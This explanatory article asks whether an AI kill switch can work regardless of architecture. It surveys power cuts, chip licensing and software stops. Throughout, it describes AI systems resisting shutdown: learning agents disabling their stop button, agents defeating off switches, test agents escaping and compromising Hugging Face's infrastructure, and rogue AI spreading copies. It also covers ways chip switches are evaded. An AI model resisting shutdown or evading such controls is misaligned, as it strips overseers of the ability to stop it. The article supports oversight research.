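# Can an AI kill switch be designed without knowing the AI's architecture?

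## What an AI kill switch is and why its design might depend on the AI

A kill switch is a safety device that shuts off a machine in an emergency, when nobody can shut it down in the usual way. Unlike a normal shutdown, which turns things off in order to protect the equipment, a kill switch stops the operation as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine. It has to be simple enough for a panicked operator or a passer-by to use. Examples include the red emergency-stop button on a lathe and the scram of a nuclear reactor, which pushes control rods into the core to end the chain reaction.

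A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while a person keeps doing something. Train drivers hold down a handle or pedal, and if they let go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. The safeguard failed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, when a driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Modern trains therefore add a buzzer that the driver has to answer every minute or so.

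An AI kill switch is a means of quickly halting a running AI system, whatever it is doing. Published definitions differ over what has to halt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines an "off switch" as any mechanism that allows the effective shutdown of a system. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) requires only that the task in progress stop, but it must stop before any harmful action completes. Neither definition implies a physical switch. In July 2026, two US politicians wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a company to shut down an AI model. The broadcaster DW explained that the company would comply by disabling or throttling several technical processes.

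### What there is to switch off

What people call "an AI" has several parts, and a kill switch could act on any of them. The model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights are the numbers that make up the network, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as code, file systems, browsers and outside services. The agent program is ordinary software that provides this access by passing the model's outputs to tools, accounts and devices. For example, when the model produces a request to open a web page, the agent program opens the page and feeds the contents back to the model. Ending the agent program stops the actions but leaves the model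 intact, so the model could start again under another program.

"Architecture" here means how an AI system is built, at three levels: the model and its learning method, the software that runs the model, and the hardware underneath. Two systems can use the same model with different software and hardware. Four examples show how much the meaning of "off" can vary.

- **A language model served from a data centre.** "Off" means that the operator's servers stop answering requests with it.
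- **An open-weight model on private computers**, that is, a model whose developer has published the weights. "Off" means that every copy stops, on every machine whose owner has downloaded one.
- **A robot that keeps learning.** "Off" means that the body comes to rest without hurting anybody and that the robot does not learn from the experience to avoid the next stop.
- **A group of agents spread over several cloud services.** "Off" means that all the agents halt, at every provider, along with the jobs they have started elsewhere.

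Perez recounts two events from the summer of 2026 that show the first and last of these in practice. On June 12 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It could do this because it controlled the service, and by July 1 it had restored access in stages. In July some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it had no way to switch off the agents themselves, whose owner it did not know. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

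### The argument that no one design will do

Cases like these suggest an argument, which runs as follows:

1. A stop works by acting on some part of a system.
2. Which part suffices depends on how the system is built.
3. AI systems differ from one another, and nobody knows what future ones will be like.
4. So no one design of kill switch can cover them all.

The argument has no standard statement. Its premises appear separately in legal scholarship, research agendas and the trade press, usually from people making some other point.

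Premise 1 is close to a definition, and Perez makes it more specific. His analysis of any stop begins with what he calls technical affordances, meaning what can stop, at what site, how quickly and with what collateral harm. For AI agents, he lists hard stops that revoke a system's identity and authorisations, soft stops that remove its permissions or tools, and enforcement in the computing hardware. Commercial products already work at more than one of these sites. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work.

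Premise 2 has the most support. Perez writes that whether and how interruption is possible "depends on the technology at issue", and that for AI one must first ask what it means to stop a language model deployed at scale. The trade publication A-Team Insight made the same point when discussing a British proposal for emergency powers over data centres. It judged that such powers could be effective for a workload concentrated in one British facility, but that an application distributed over cloud regions, model providers and third-party services might carry on elsewhere after the local part had stopped. Axios writes that companies could turn off individual servers, but that "there's no single plug to pull" because strong AI systems run across many of them. *The Singapore Consensus* also cites the distributed nature of systems as a reason shutdown is hard.

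Some evidence from real incidents also fits premise 2. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing varied with the kind of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, it was mostly legal authority, since somebody had the practical means to intervene. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. These codings deserve caution because they are language models' judgements about what might have been done.

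For premise 3, Perez points out that only some learning algorithms can be made "safely interruptible", meaning that repeated interruptions do not teach them to avoid or seek interruption. A system may also change after its switch is designed. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that an AI system may develop new capabilities or features that allow it to resist its programmers' intervention, and concludes that switch-off mechanisms should be a priority during system design. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a strategic research agenda, includes among its open questions how an international "Off Switch" should be designed in detail and what level of proliferation, for example through the publication of a dangerous model's weights, would make one infeasible.

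Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, gave an early version of the conclusion in 2016, when he welcomed new research on keeping a learning system from interfering with its own stop button. "The kill switch needs to be designed into the overall system", he said in CIO's *Google DeepMind’s kill switch research may ease A.I. fears*; otherwise it would be open to security problems and perhaps to machines trying to get round it. He compared the alternative to designing a car and only afterwards adding the brakes. Strictly, this is a claim about timing. Engineers need to know the system to build the switch together with it, but the claim leaves open how similar different systems' switches would be, since car brakes are much alike even though they have been designed into cars for a century.

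Premise 2 is ambiguous, and the conclusion needs the stronger version. The most convenient part to act on may well vary from system to system, but some other part, common to all of them, might still always work. Every AI runs on hardware that needs power, so cutting the power to all of the hardware would stop any system. The difficulty with the open-weight model is that nobody can reach all of its hardware. The conclusion requires that no common part be within reach in every case, which does not follow from the fact that systems differ. Premise 3 has a gap too. If nobody knows what future systems will be like, nobody can confirm today that a given design will fit them, but it might still fit.

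### The switch as a property of the surroundings

One direct challenge to premise 2 draws on industrial stop devices. Lee and colleagues observe that with emergency-stop buttons, dead man's controls and scram rods, the ability to halt a running process belongs to the deployment environment, not to the process. The stop button on a lathe, for example, cuts the motor whatever the lathe is turning, so nobody redesigns it when the workpiece changes. If the same is true of AI, the kill switch belongs in the environment around the model, and its design doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

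People who sell and write about business software have adopted the idea. According to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, the switch is a separate control plane (a command channel kept apart from the work itself) outside the model's reasoning loop, so the agent cannot ignore or disable it. *The Singapore Consensus* partly supports this. It calls conventional monitoring and intervention methods, including off switches, "system-agnostic", but distinguishes them from methods for powerful systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them.

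The argument holds for the model, since an engineer who can shut off servers doesn't need to know what kind of network they are running. But the surroundings are the other two levels of architecture, the software and the hardware. Those differ as much as models do, and the switch still depends on them. To stop agents on several cloud services, somebody has to know which services, accounts and credentials the agents use. When a published model runs on private computers, the surroundings belong to strangers.

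It also assumes that the process does not react to the switch. Perez remarks that nothing but physics makes a moving train or a chemical reaction hard to stop, whereas an AI agent that is capable enough could work out how its off switch operates and take steps to defeat it. Whether a separate control plane is out of an agent's reach therefore depends on what the agent can access in the particular installation.

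The kind of switch that Lee and colleagues test illustrates their own principle awkwardly. They distinguish an internal kill switch, which modifies the agent (its weights, its standing instructions, the software that runs it) and needs privileged access, from an external one, which acts only through what the agent takes in. Their external switches are pieces of text on a web page that the agent is visiting, so anybody who controls the page can install one. But unlike a scram rod in a nuclear reactor, such a switch works only if the agent reads the text and complies. Compliance in their tests varied strongly with the underlying model, so a switch located entirely in the environment can still depend on the inside of the AI for its effect.

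### Three things that "general design" can mean

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "design", which can mean specifying a requirement (the result to be achieved), an interface (the signals a system must accept), or a mechanism (the working parts that achieve the result). A design might be general in one of these senses but not in the others.

The emergency stop on ordinary machinery is general in the first sense and very nearly in the second. European law requires one on most types of machine, with exceptions such as hand-held tools. The control is much the same everywhere, a conspicuous button that anyone can press. It is commonly wired into a normally closed circuit, which carries current during normal operation. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the machine. A severed wire does the same, so such a fault stops the machine instead of disabling the emergency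 stop.

Beyond that, emergency stops differ from machine to machine. On a large ship, the button moves the fuel pumps to their stop position, which starves the engines; if the ship has a controllable-pitch propeller, the button may instead disconnect the engine from the propeller. On a fairground ride, electric power typically holds the brakes off, so cutting the power clamps them on. If the brakes needed power to engage, cutting it would leave the cars coasting. Lawmakers can require an emergency stop without knowing how the machine works, but the engineer who designs the stop has to know.

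Requirements of this sort exist for AI as well. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls for documentation of the technical options for shutting down the whole application and specific subfunctions. Developers should also have checked the other components and business processes that use those functions, and have prepared measures to compensate for their loss. These requirements don't refer to any working part and could apply to all four example systems, although the open-weight model might have no means of shutdown to document, which would make the first requirement impossible to meet.

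Perez accepts premise 2 but still proposes a general rule. He argues that a single kill switch cannot govern a technology that is distributed and may resist, and he recommends that the law require people to keep a working stop at every point from which somebody could halt an AI agent. Everyone would have the same duty, but the means of meeting it would differ from site to site. The argument against a universal design, if it succeeds, therefore rules out a universal mechanism but barely weakens the case for a universal requirement.

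Kill switches built into an interface are a contested middle case. One option is a stop command that every agent program must obey. Another is AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation and stop when it expires, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024, according to Axios. Neither design depends on the model's inner workings, but both need someone to build the interface in and keep it connected. The owner of a private computer can run published weights under a program that ignores the stop command, on a chip that doesn't require authorisation.

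### The parts of a shutdown mechanism

How much a designer can decide in advance depends on the part of the shutdown mechanism. The part most like an everyday switch is what the mechanism acts on, which could be the power supply, the chips, the running software, the agent's credentials, or the AI's own willingness to stop.

A kill switch may also affect the AI's behaviour. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, the researchers whose work prompted Moorhead's remark, considered a learning agent that a human operator occasionally interrupts with a big red button. In the long run, the agent might learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button. Using the switch could therefore cause it to fail later, depending on how the system learns.

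A kill switch also needs a trigger, which may be a person, a measurement or a rule. Without one, even a flawless mechanism is useless. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026, his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, though it worked. He died ten days later. An escalator is about the easiest case, since anyone can see the danger and nobody needs permission to stop it.

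Finally, stopping a system can leave it in a dangerous state. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. *The Singapore Consensus* gives driving as an example of a task that some other system must take over after a shutdown. Cutting the power is one of the most general ways to stop a machine, but it can still leave a driverless car standing in the fast lane of a motorway.

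## Cutting off power and computing hardware

Every AI, including any not yet invented, needs power and computing hardware, and cutting them off doesn't require the AI's cooperation. A persuasive system might talk an operator out of shutting off its power, but it can't do anything once the power is off.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency plan on AI's dependence on physical infrastructure. He argues that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get round. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. It would need all five to operate globally, but some of them could be enough to keep it running in one region.

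Hardware is also easier to keep track of than software such as model weights, which are just files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the engineering, cites three advantages from earlier research. Large training runs are detectable because they need big facilities that draw a lot of power. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and they can measure computing by the number of operations.

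Whether anybody can reach the hardware in time, though, depends on the particular installation.

### Shutting down a data centre

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is confined to data centres. For a language model served to the public, it would go roughly like this:

1. The operator finds every machine that is running the model. A busy service has copies in several buildings, and the software that shares out requests will send them to whichever copies are left.
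2. The operator decides how much to cut. Other customers' work may share the building. Without a record of which machines run what, the choice is between leaving some copies running and cutting off the neighbours too.
3. Staff disconnect every source of power. Data centres usually have batteries that take over the moment the mains fails and diesel generators that start soon afterwards, so opening the mains switch alone would achieve nothing until the fuel ran out. Staff must disable the backup supply as well, or disconnect the servers from both supplies at once.
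4. Staff confirm from power meters and network traffic that the machines are off.
5. Somebody makes sure that they stay off. The weights survive on storage, and servers often restart their jobs automatically when the power returns.

This procedure would work on any kind of network, but it would require an inventory of machines, a wiring diagram and a list of tenants. Step 3 also works against the building's design, since its designers spent heavily to keep the servers running through a power failure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore lists, among its questions about emergencies, whether a data centre has several independent ways to be shut off, which would give the shutdown the same redundancy as the power supply it has to overcome.

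For step 5, Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident, from "threat neutralization", which removes its cause. If the operator restores power before removing the cause, the incident can start again. Removing the cause might be simple after an accident, for instance by disabling whatever let several systems coordinate. It would be much harder with a hostile system, which might have left dormant copies on other devices.

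*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the simple case for switching off an AI: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A model with clear operating boundaries and a tested shutdown procedure can meet all three conditions. Even then, cutting the power does not undo what other people and systems have already done with the model's outputs.

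The first condition was not met in the Hugging Face intrusion that Perez describes. For the four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, the only people who could have shut the agents down did not know they had a reason to.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether we could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. In his essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, he focuses on the mechanics and leaves aside whether an AI would want to avoid being switched off. He names six properties that make any system harder to unplug. A system with enough of just one of them can be very hard to stop.

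Rapidity and imperceptibility both leave people less time to act. Even people who hold the switch may react too late if a system becomes powerful quickly, or if they fail to notice its power or mistake its aims. Sourbut points out that foresight and fast reactions can each make up for a lack of the other. He thinks faster shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centres would, on their own, be only "a minor palliative".

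Robustness and expansionism increase the number of targets that anyone trying to stop an AI system must find and disable separately. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, so they build in spare components. An expansionist system copies itself or acquires resources, and people may copy it too. Sourbut admits that he doesn't know how to counter robustness, since it is desirable in every other respect.

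Dependence makes people reluctant to use the switch, because unplugging a system that supports livelihoods or essential services harms those who rely on it and gives them a reason to resist. Sourbut asks who the "we" in "can we unplug it" would be. He expected dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other properties, as much through emotional attachment to AI companions as through economic reliance. The last property, defence, covers anything that protects a system from interference, including weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal rights.

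These obstacles are plausible, but Sourbut argues for them mostly by analogy with companies, diseases and other things that are hard to stop, and doesn't claim that the list is complete. The list is still useful here because most of the properties depend on how people deploy a system. A mediocre chatbot that a hospital relies on may be harder to unplug than a far more capable model on one isolated server. The main exception is imperceptibility. Sourbut notes that researchers cannot yet read a large neural network's goals from its inner workings, so the kind of model affects whether anyone notices in time that it needs stopping.

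### Off switches for the whole world

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposes an international "Off Switch". This is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, halt all dangerous AI development and deployment for years or decades. It could also be designed to allow a shorter pause or a halt to only certain activities. The institute leaves open whether a version covering only the United States would be a useful start, and how to keep a misaligned AI from using the switch to shut down other AI systems.

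Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a narrower "Compute Pause Button". It would prevent training runs above a set number of operations by combining restrictions in the chips, a register of who holds them, and controls on their production and export. The threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. An already trained model could keep running below the threshold, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

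Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to find out. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires access but no new technology. Alternatively, a chip could answer signed challenges from servers at known locations. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay in its reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

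Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Covert sites are hard to detect, and a training run can be divided among many small ones, whereas the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. They think running copies of a finished model are hard to monitor, because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and to monitor it closely.

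If the weights do get out and nobody knows where the copies are running, only crude options remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the think tank RAND, considers three that the United States might attempt alone against an AI that had spread around the world.

- **Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would be needed to cover the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength. A windowless building with metal cladding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the computers inside might survive while the electricity grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.
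- **Shutting down the internet.** The authorities could disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a complete shutdown would only hinder copies from spreading and coordinating, and each would go on computing.
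- **Hostile software.** Specialised programs could spread from machine to machine, deleting the rogue AI or using up its computing resources. They remain speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He leaves data-centre power cuts out of the comparison because they are too local, but says that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region might well be better than a pulse if the targets are known. The pulse is the most destructive of the three options, but it is also about as general as a kill switch can be, because it works regardless of the model, the make of chip or the owner's wishes.

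Gruetzemacher's plan escalates similarly. Its mildest measures isolate particular systems, while its most severe shut down power and production to prevent something worse, despite the catastrophic damage this would cause. Losing power could disable life-support equipment that, he writes, billions of people might depend on. He therefore recommends making food and medicine supplies more resilient beforehand, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the population to survive it.

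### Chips that need permission to run

A power cut works only on hardware that somebody has found. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove this requirement with a dead man's switch, which halts a chip unless it keeps receiving fresh permission to run. He proposes this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. With the switch, the authorities don't need to find a smuggled chip, because its owner has to come to them for permission to keep it running.

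Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on. The block then goes through a cycle:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser, perhaps a regulator.
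2. If the authoriser approves, it issues a licence for that nonce and signs it with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature using a matching public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would help in forging licences. The nonce prevents replay, which means submitting an old licence again. A licence works only for the number it was issued for, and the next number will be different. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, every block receiving two licences a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 × 10¹² licences, against 2¹²⁸ possible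 numbers, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵, having multiplied out to ten times as many licences, but either figure is negligible.)

The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attacks. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, since a few faults are enough to spoil the chip's calculations. A voltage spike or a laser can't reliably disrupt a circuit even once, and editing the circuits with a focused ion beam would take thousands of precise cuts on every chip. Even 10,000 blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

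Petrie also proposes putting several designs on one chip, in case one has an unknown weakness. One variant uses no cryptography. The authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know half of the secret and have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits needed to forge the next licence. At one attempt a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

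The design exists only on paper, and Ansari doubts one of its central numbers, the 40,000 transistors per block. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals has shown that circuits need extra area to resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be tight with those protections added. The design could still work with larger blocks, but it would be more expensive.

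### A version for chips that already exist

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a switch that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, since new hardware takes years to design. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device at its lowest level. Each licence is a small file that specifies a chip, the number of clock cycles it may run, and the licence's serial number. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. When the cycles run out, the chip halts and looks for another licence. The scheme, known as offline licensing, never requires the chip to be online because the owner can deliver licences by hand.

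A chip needs three features to support it:

- Firmware verification, which stops the owner from loading altered firmware without the licence check.
- Rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older official version that lacks the check.
- Secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that the chip can record which licences it has used. A chip without it could request a new licence at every start instead.

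Nvidia's published description of the H100 implies that the chip has all three, although Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. But a firmware switch is a single mechanism, and an attacker with the right equipment has to defeat it only once per chip. A flaw in one official firmware release would also let owners escape the switch permanently if they had never installed a later release.

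### How quickly a withheld licence stops a chip

If a licence allows 10²⁰ operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, the licence lasts 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the authoriser decides to stop the chip just after renewing its licence, the chip can run for about another 28 hours. If the decision comes at a random moment, the average wait is about 14 hours.

The licence limits the number of operations, not the time over which they run. The owner can perform at most 10²⁰ more operations, but at a tenth of full speed these would last more than eleven days. Any spare licences add to the total. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests, for the firmware version, that before issuing new licences regulators demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

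Shorter licences would make the switch faster. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of its models, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. A licence that met this deadline on the same chip could allow no more than 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the owner would have to renew it 16 times a day. Any interruption in the licence supply longer than 90 minutes would then halt every chip that depended on it. Petrie therefore recommends validity periods of days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The example licence in his firmware paper is for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

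Licensing is therefore too slow for an emergency that unfolds in minutes, but it works well with a power cut, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its unused allowance when it is switched off. If the authorities can reach the building, they can cut the power to stop the chips at once, then withhold licences so that the chips remain unusable when the power returns.

### Which of these methods exist yet

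Ansari rates 20 hardware methods for governing AI on a four-point scale. Methods rated "usable now" have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research. Methods that "need research" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods are concepts with no clear route to being built. Some methods appear in more than one column because Ansari rates their variants separately.

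| Purpose | Usable now | Near-term | Needs research | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hardware and its uses | Cloud billing records; recognising AI work among cooperative users; power metering; trade data; site inspections | Recognising disguised AI work; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips by signal delay; chip registries | Counting operations on the chip | |
| Stopping or limiting computing | Refusal of service by cloud providers | External limits on cluster size | Embedded off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware | Limits on data links built into chips; joint cryptographic approval of training runs |
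| Proving what hardware is doing | | Signed reports from chips, using commercial technology | Signed reports that withstand attacks by states; proof of how a model was trained; separate "guarantee processors" | |
| Legal and supply controls | Export controls; reporting of large training runs | Comprehensive controls on chip production | | |

Refusal of service by a cloud provider is the only listed method that directly stops computing and is usable now. It does not affect customers who own their hardware or can move to a provider in another country. Most of the other methods in the first column help people find or count hardware. The list does not include disconnecting a building. Ansari took the ratings from published papers and chose the more cautious rating where they disagreed.

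Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. During that time, governments may lose the power to require the controls. A handful of companies now make nearly all advanced chips, so a rule that binds those companies covers almost the whole supply, but it will no longer do so if other countries learn to make comparable chips.

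### What chip makers and their customers would have to accept

Petrie acknowledges that embedded switches would burden chipmakers. The blocks take up little space but complicate the layout, and a faulty block could disable a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. He argues that chip designers already combine many circuits from outside suppliers and have established ways of dealing with faulty ones. Switches might even help chipmakers commercially, because a government that could disable exported chips might allow sales to customers whom export controls now exclude.

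The signing keys are a more serious worry, since they would be a kill switch for an entire industry. Destroying them would permanently disable the chips, and a thief could use them to issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together. He would also have someone other than the manufacturer decide who gets a licence, because the manufacturer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity.

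Customers also have reason to be suspicious. A data centre that handles secrets may have no outside connections at all, yet every renewal requires it to export about 10 kilobytes of what are supposed to be random numbers. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so the customer cannot tell by inspecting the export whether it contains anything else. Petrie responds that outsiders would have to examine the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys in detail, which would still require a good deal of trust from a customer such as a foreign defence ministry.

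Remote disablement faces a political objection that engineering cannot settle. Ansari observes that it would give a few chip-producing states, especially the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for such schemes, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors. A group of governments could share control by requiring most or all of them to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds and rates the technology itself higher.

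Ansari also argues that how secure the switches need to be depends on who might try to break them. Against companies and criminal groups, it is enough that breaking a switch costs more than obeying the rules. A state with its own semiconductor laboratory could probably defeat the switch on individual chips, though not cheaply on thousands of them, so against states the aim should be to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find. That standard is reasonable for a treaty, but a kill switch has to meet a higher one, because evidence of tampering doesn't stop a system running on the altered chips.

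### How general the switch really is

Petrie's switch halts a chip whatever model it is running, but its design depends heavily on the chip. The designers have to choose which operations the blocks will control, and auditors have to check each layout for paths that bypass the blocks. Petrie writes that the difficulty of even the firmware version depends on architectural details that chip makers do not publish. The licence can be standard, and he suggests the same format for firmware and hardware, but the working parts have to be redesigned for each family of chips.

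A manufacturer can offer new firmware for chips it has already sold, but the owner has to install it. Petrie suggests compelling owners by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. As new chips are added, the older chips' share of computing power would shrink but not disappear. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the chips in use when the switch became standard would make up less than 4 per cent of the total four years later. That may be tolerable if the aim is to prevent enormous training runs, but if the aim is to stop every copy of one model, it may be more than enough hardware for the model to run on.

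Small models are even harder to shut down this way, because they can run on a laptop's ordinary processor. Ansari cites work showing that models well below the usual regulatory thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a great deal of academic and commercial computing. The most sceptical position in that survey is that AI is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. This is about right for an open-weight model on private computers, but it goes too far for the most capable models, which still need racks of specialised chips.

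The other example systems fall between these two. A learning robot carries its own battery and processor, so cutting the power to a building does not affect it. If its chip's licence ran out, the chip would halt wherever the robot was. Agents spread over several cloud services stop choosing actions once the servers running their model shut down. But the agent programs use little computing power and may be on different machines, where jobs the agents have already started can continue.

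The switch also stops harmless work, because a regulator that withholds licences from a data centre halts any medical research there along with the dangerous model. Petrie suggests that later versions could license specific weights or approved workloads, so that other work could continue. A chip would then need to recognise what it was running, and a dangerous model with slightly altered weights would no longer match the description on file. To spare the harmless work, the authorities would need to know about the particular AI, which a hardware switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

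## Stopping the software, its copies and its delegated work

Stopping an AI's software can be far more selective than cutting its power or withholding a chip's licence. An operator who knows which program is running a dangerous agent can end that program without interrupting, for example, medical research on the next server. Software stops also need no new hardware. Anthropic and Hugging Face both relied on them in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw a model from the public and Hugging Face had to expel hundreds of intruding agents.

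### The model and the program that runs it

A model's output does nothing by itself. When someone asks a model to send an email, Perez explains, the model only produces a request, which the agent program then has to carry out. An agent repeats this exchange many times:

1. The program gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model returns some text, which may contain a request, such as to search the web or delete a file.
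3. The program checks whether its settings allow the request.
4. If they do, the program carries out the request, using the accounts and passwords it holds.
5. The program adds the result to the record and returns to step 1.

Anyone who can interrupt this loop can stop the agent without doing anything to the model. If the program ends after step 2, the request is never carried out. The same applies to attempts to avoid shutdown. A command to copy the model's weights to another computer, for example, has no effect unless the program runs it and has permission to read the weights and reach the other computer.

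Perez concludes that whether the program can be stopped depends on what the model produces, what the program may do, and who controls its permissions. He argues that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it "whatever the model produces".

"The program" is his shorthand for several pieces of software. One drives the model, others connect it to its tools, and outside services, such as an email provider, run their own programs. These may be on different machines and belong to different companies. In Perez's analysis, the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. Even at a single site, a lasting halt may require permissions held by different parties.

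### Four ways to stop a program

Perez names three conventional measures: closing an account, cutting a connection and revoking credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. The simplest measure is to end the process, which is a running copy of the program.

| Stop | What it ends | What may carry on | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
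| Ending the process | One running copy of the agent program | Other copies, including automatic replacements | Which machines run the program and what restarts it |
| Revoking credentials | Access to services that accept those credentials | The program itself, and access with other credentials | Every credential the agent holds |
| Closing an account | All access through that account | Accounts elsewhere, and orders the service has already accepted | Which accounts the agent uses and who else shares them |
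| Cutting a connection | Traffic along one route | Work that needs no network, and traffic by other routes | Every route between the agent and the outside |

All four work with any model because they act on the software around it, but they require some knowledge of how the deployment is set up. Ending a process on a single computer requires the least. Ending one on a large service requires more, because operators normally run supervising software that replaces any process that fails. That software will also replace a process that was stopped deliberately, unless someone first instructs it not to.

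How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the type of credential. Some services check a central list every time someone uses a key, so a cancelled key fails at once. Others accept a signed pass until it expires, without checking a central list. A pass that lasts an hour may keep working for up to an hour after the operator cancels it, unless the service also keeps a list of cancelled passes.

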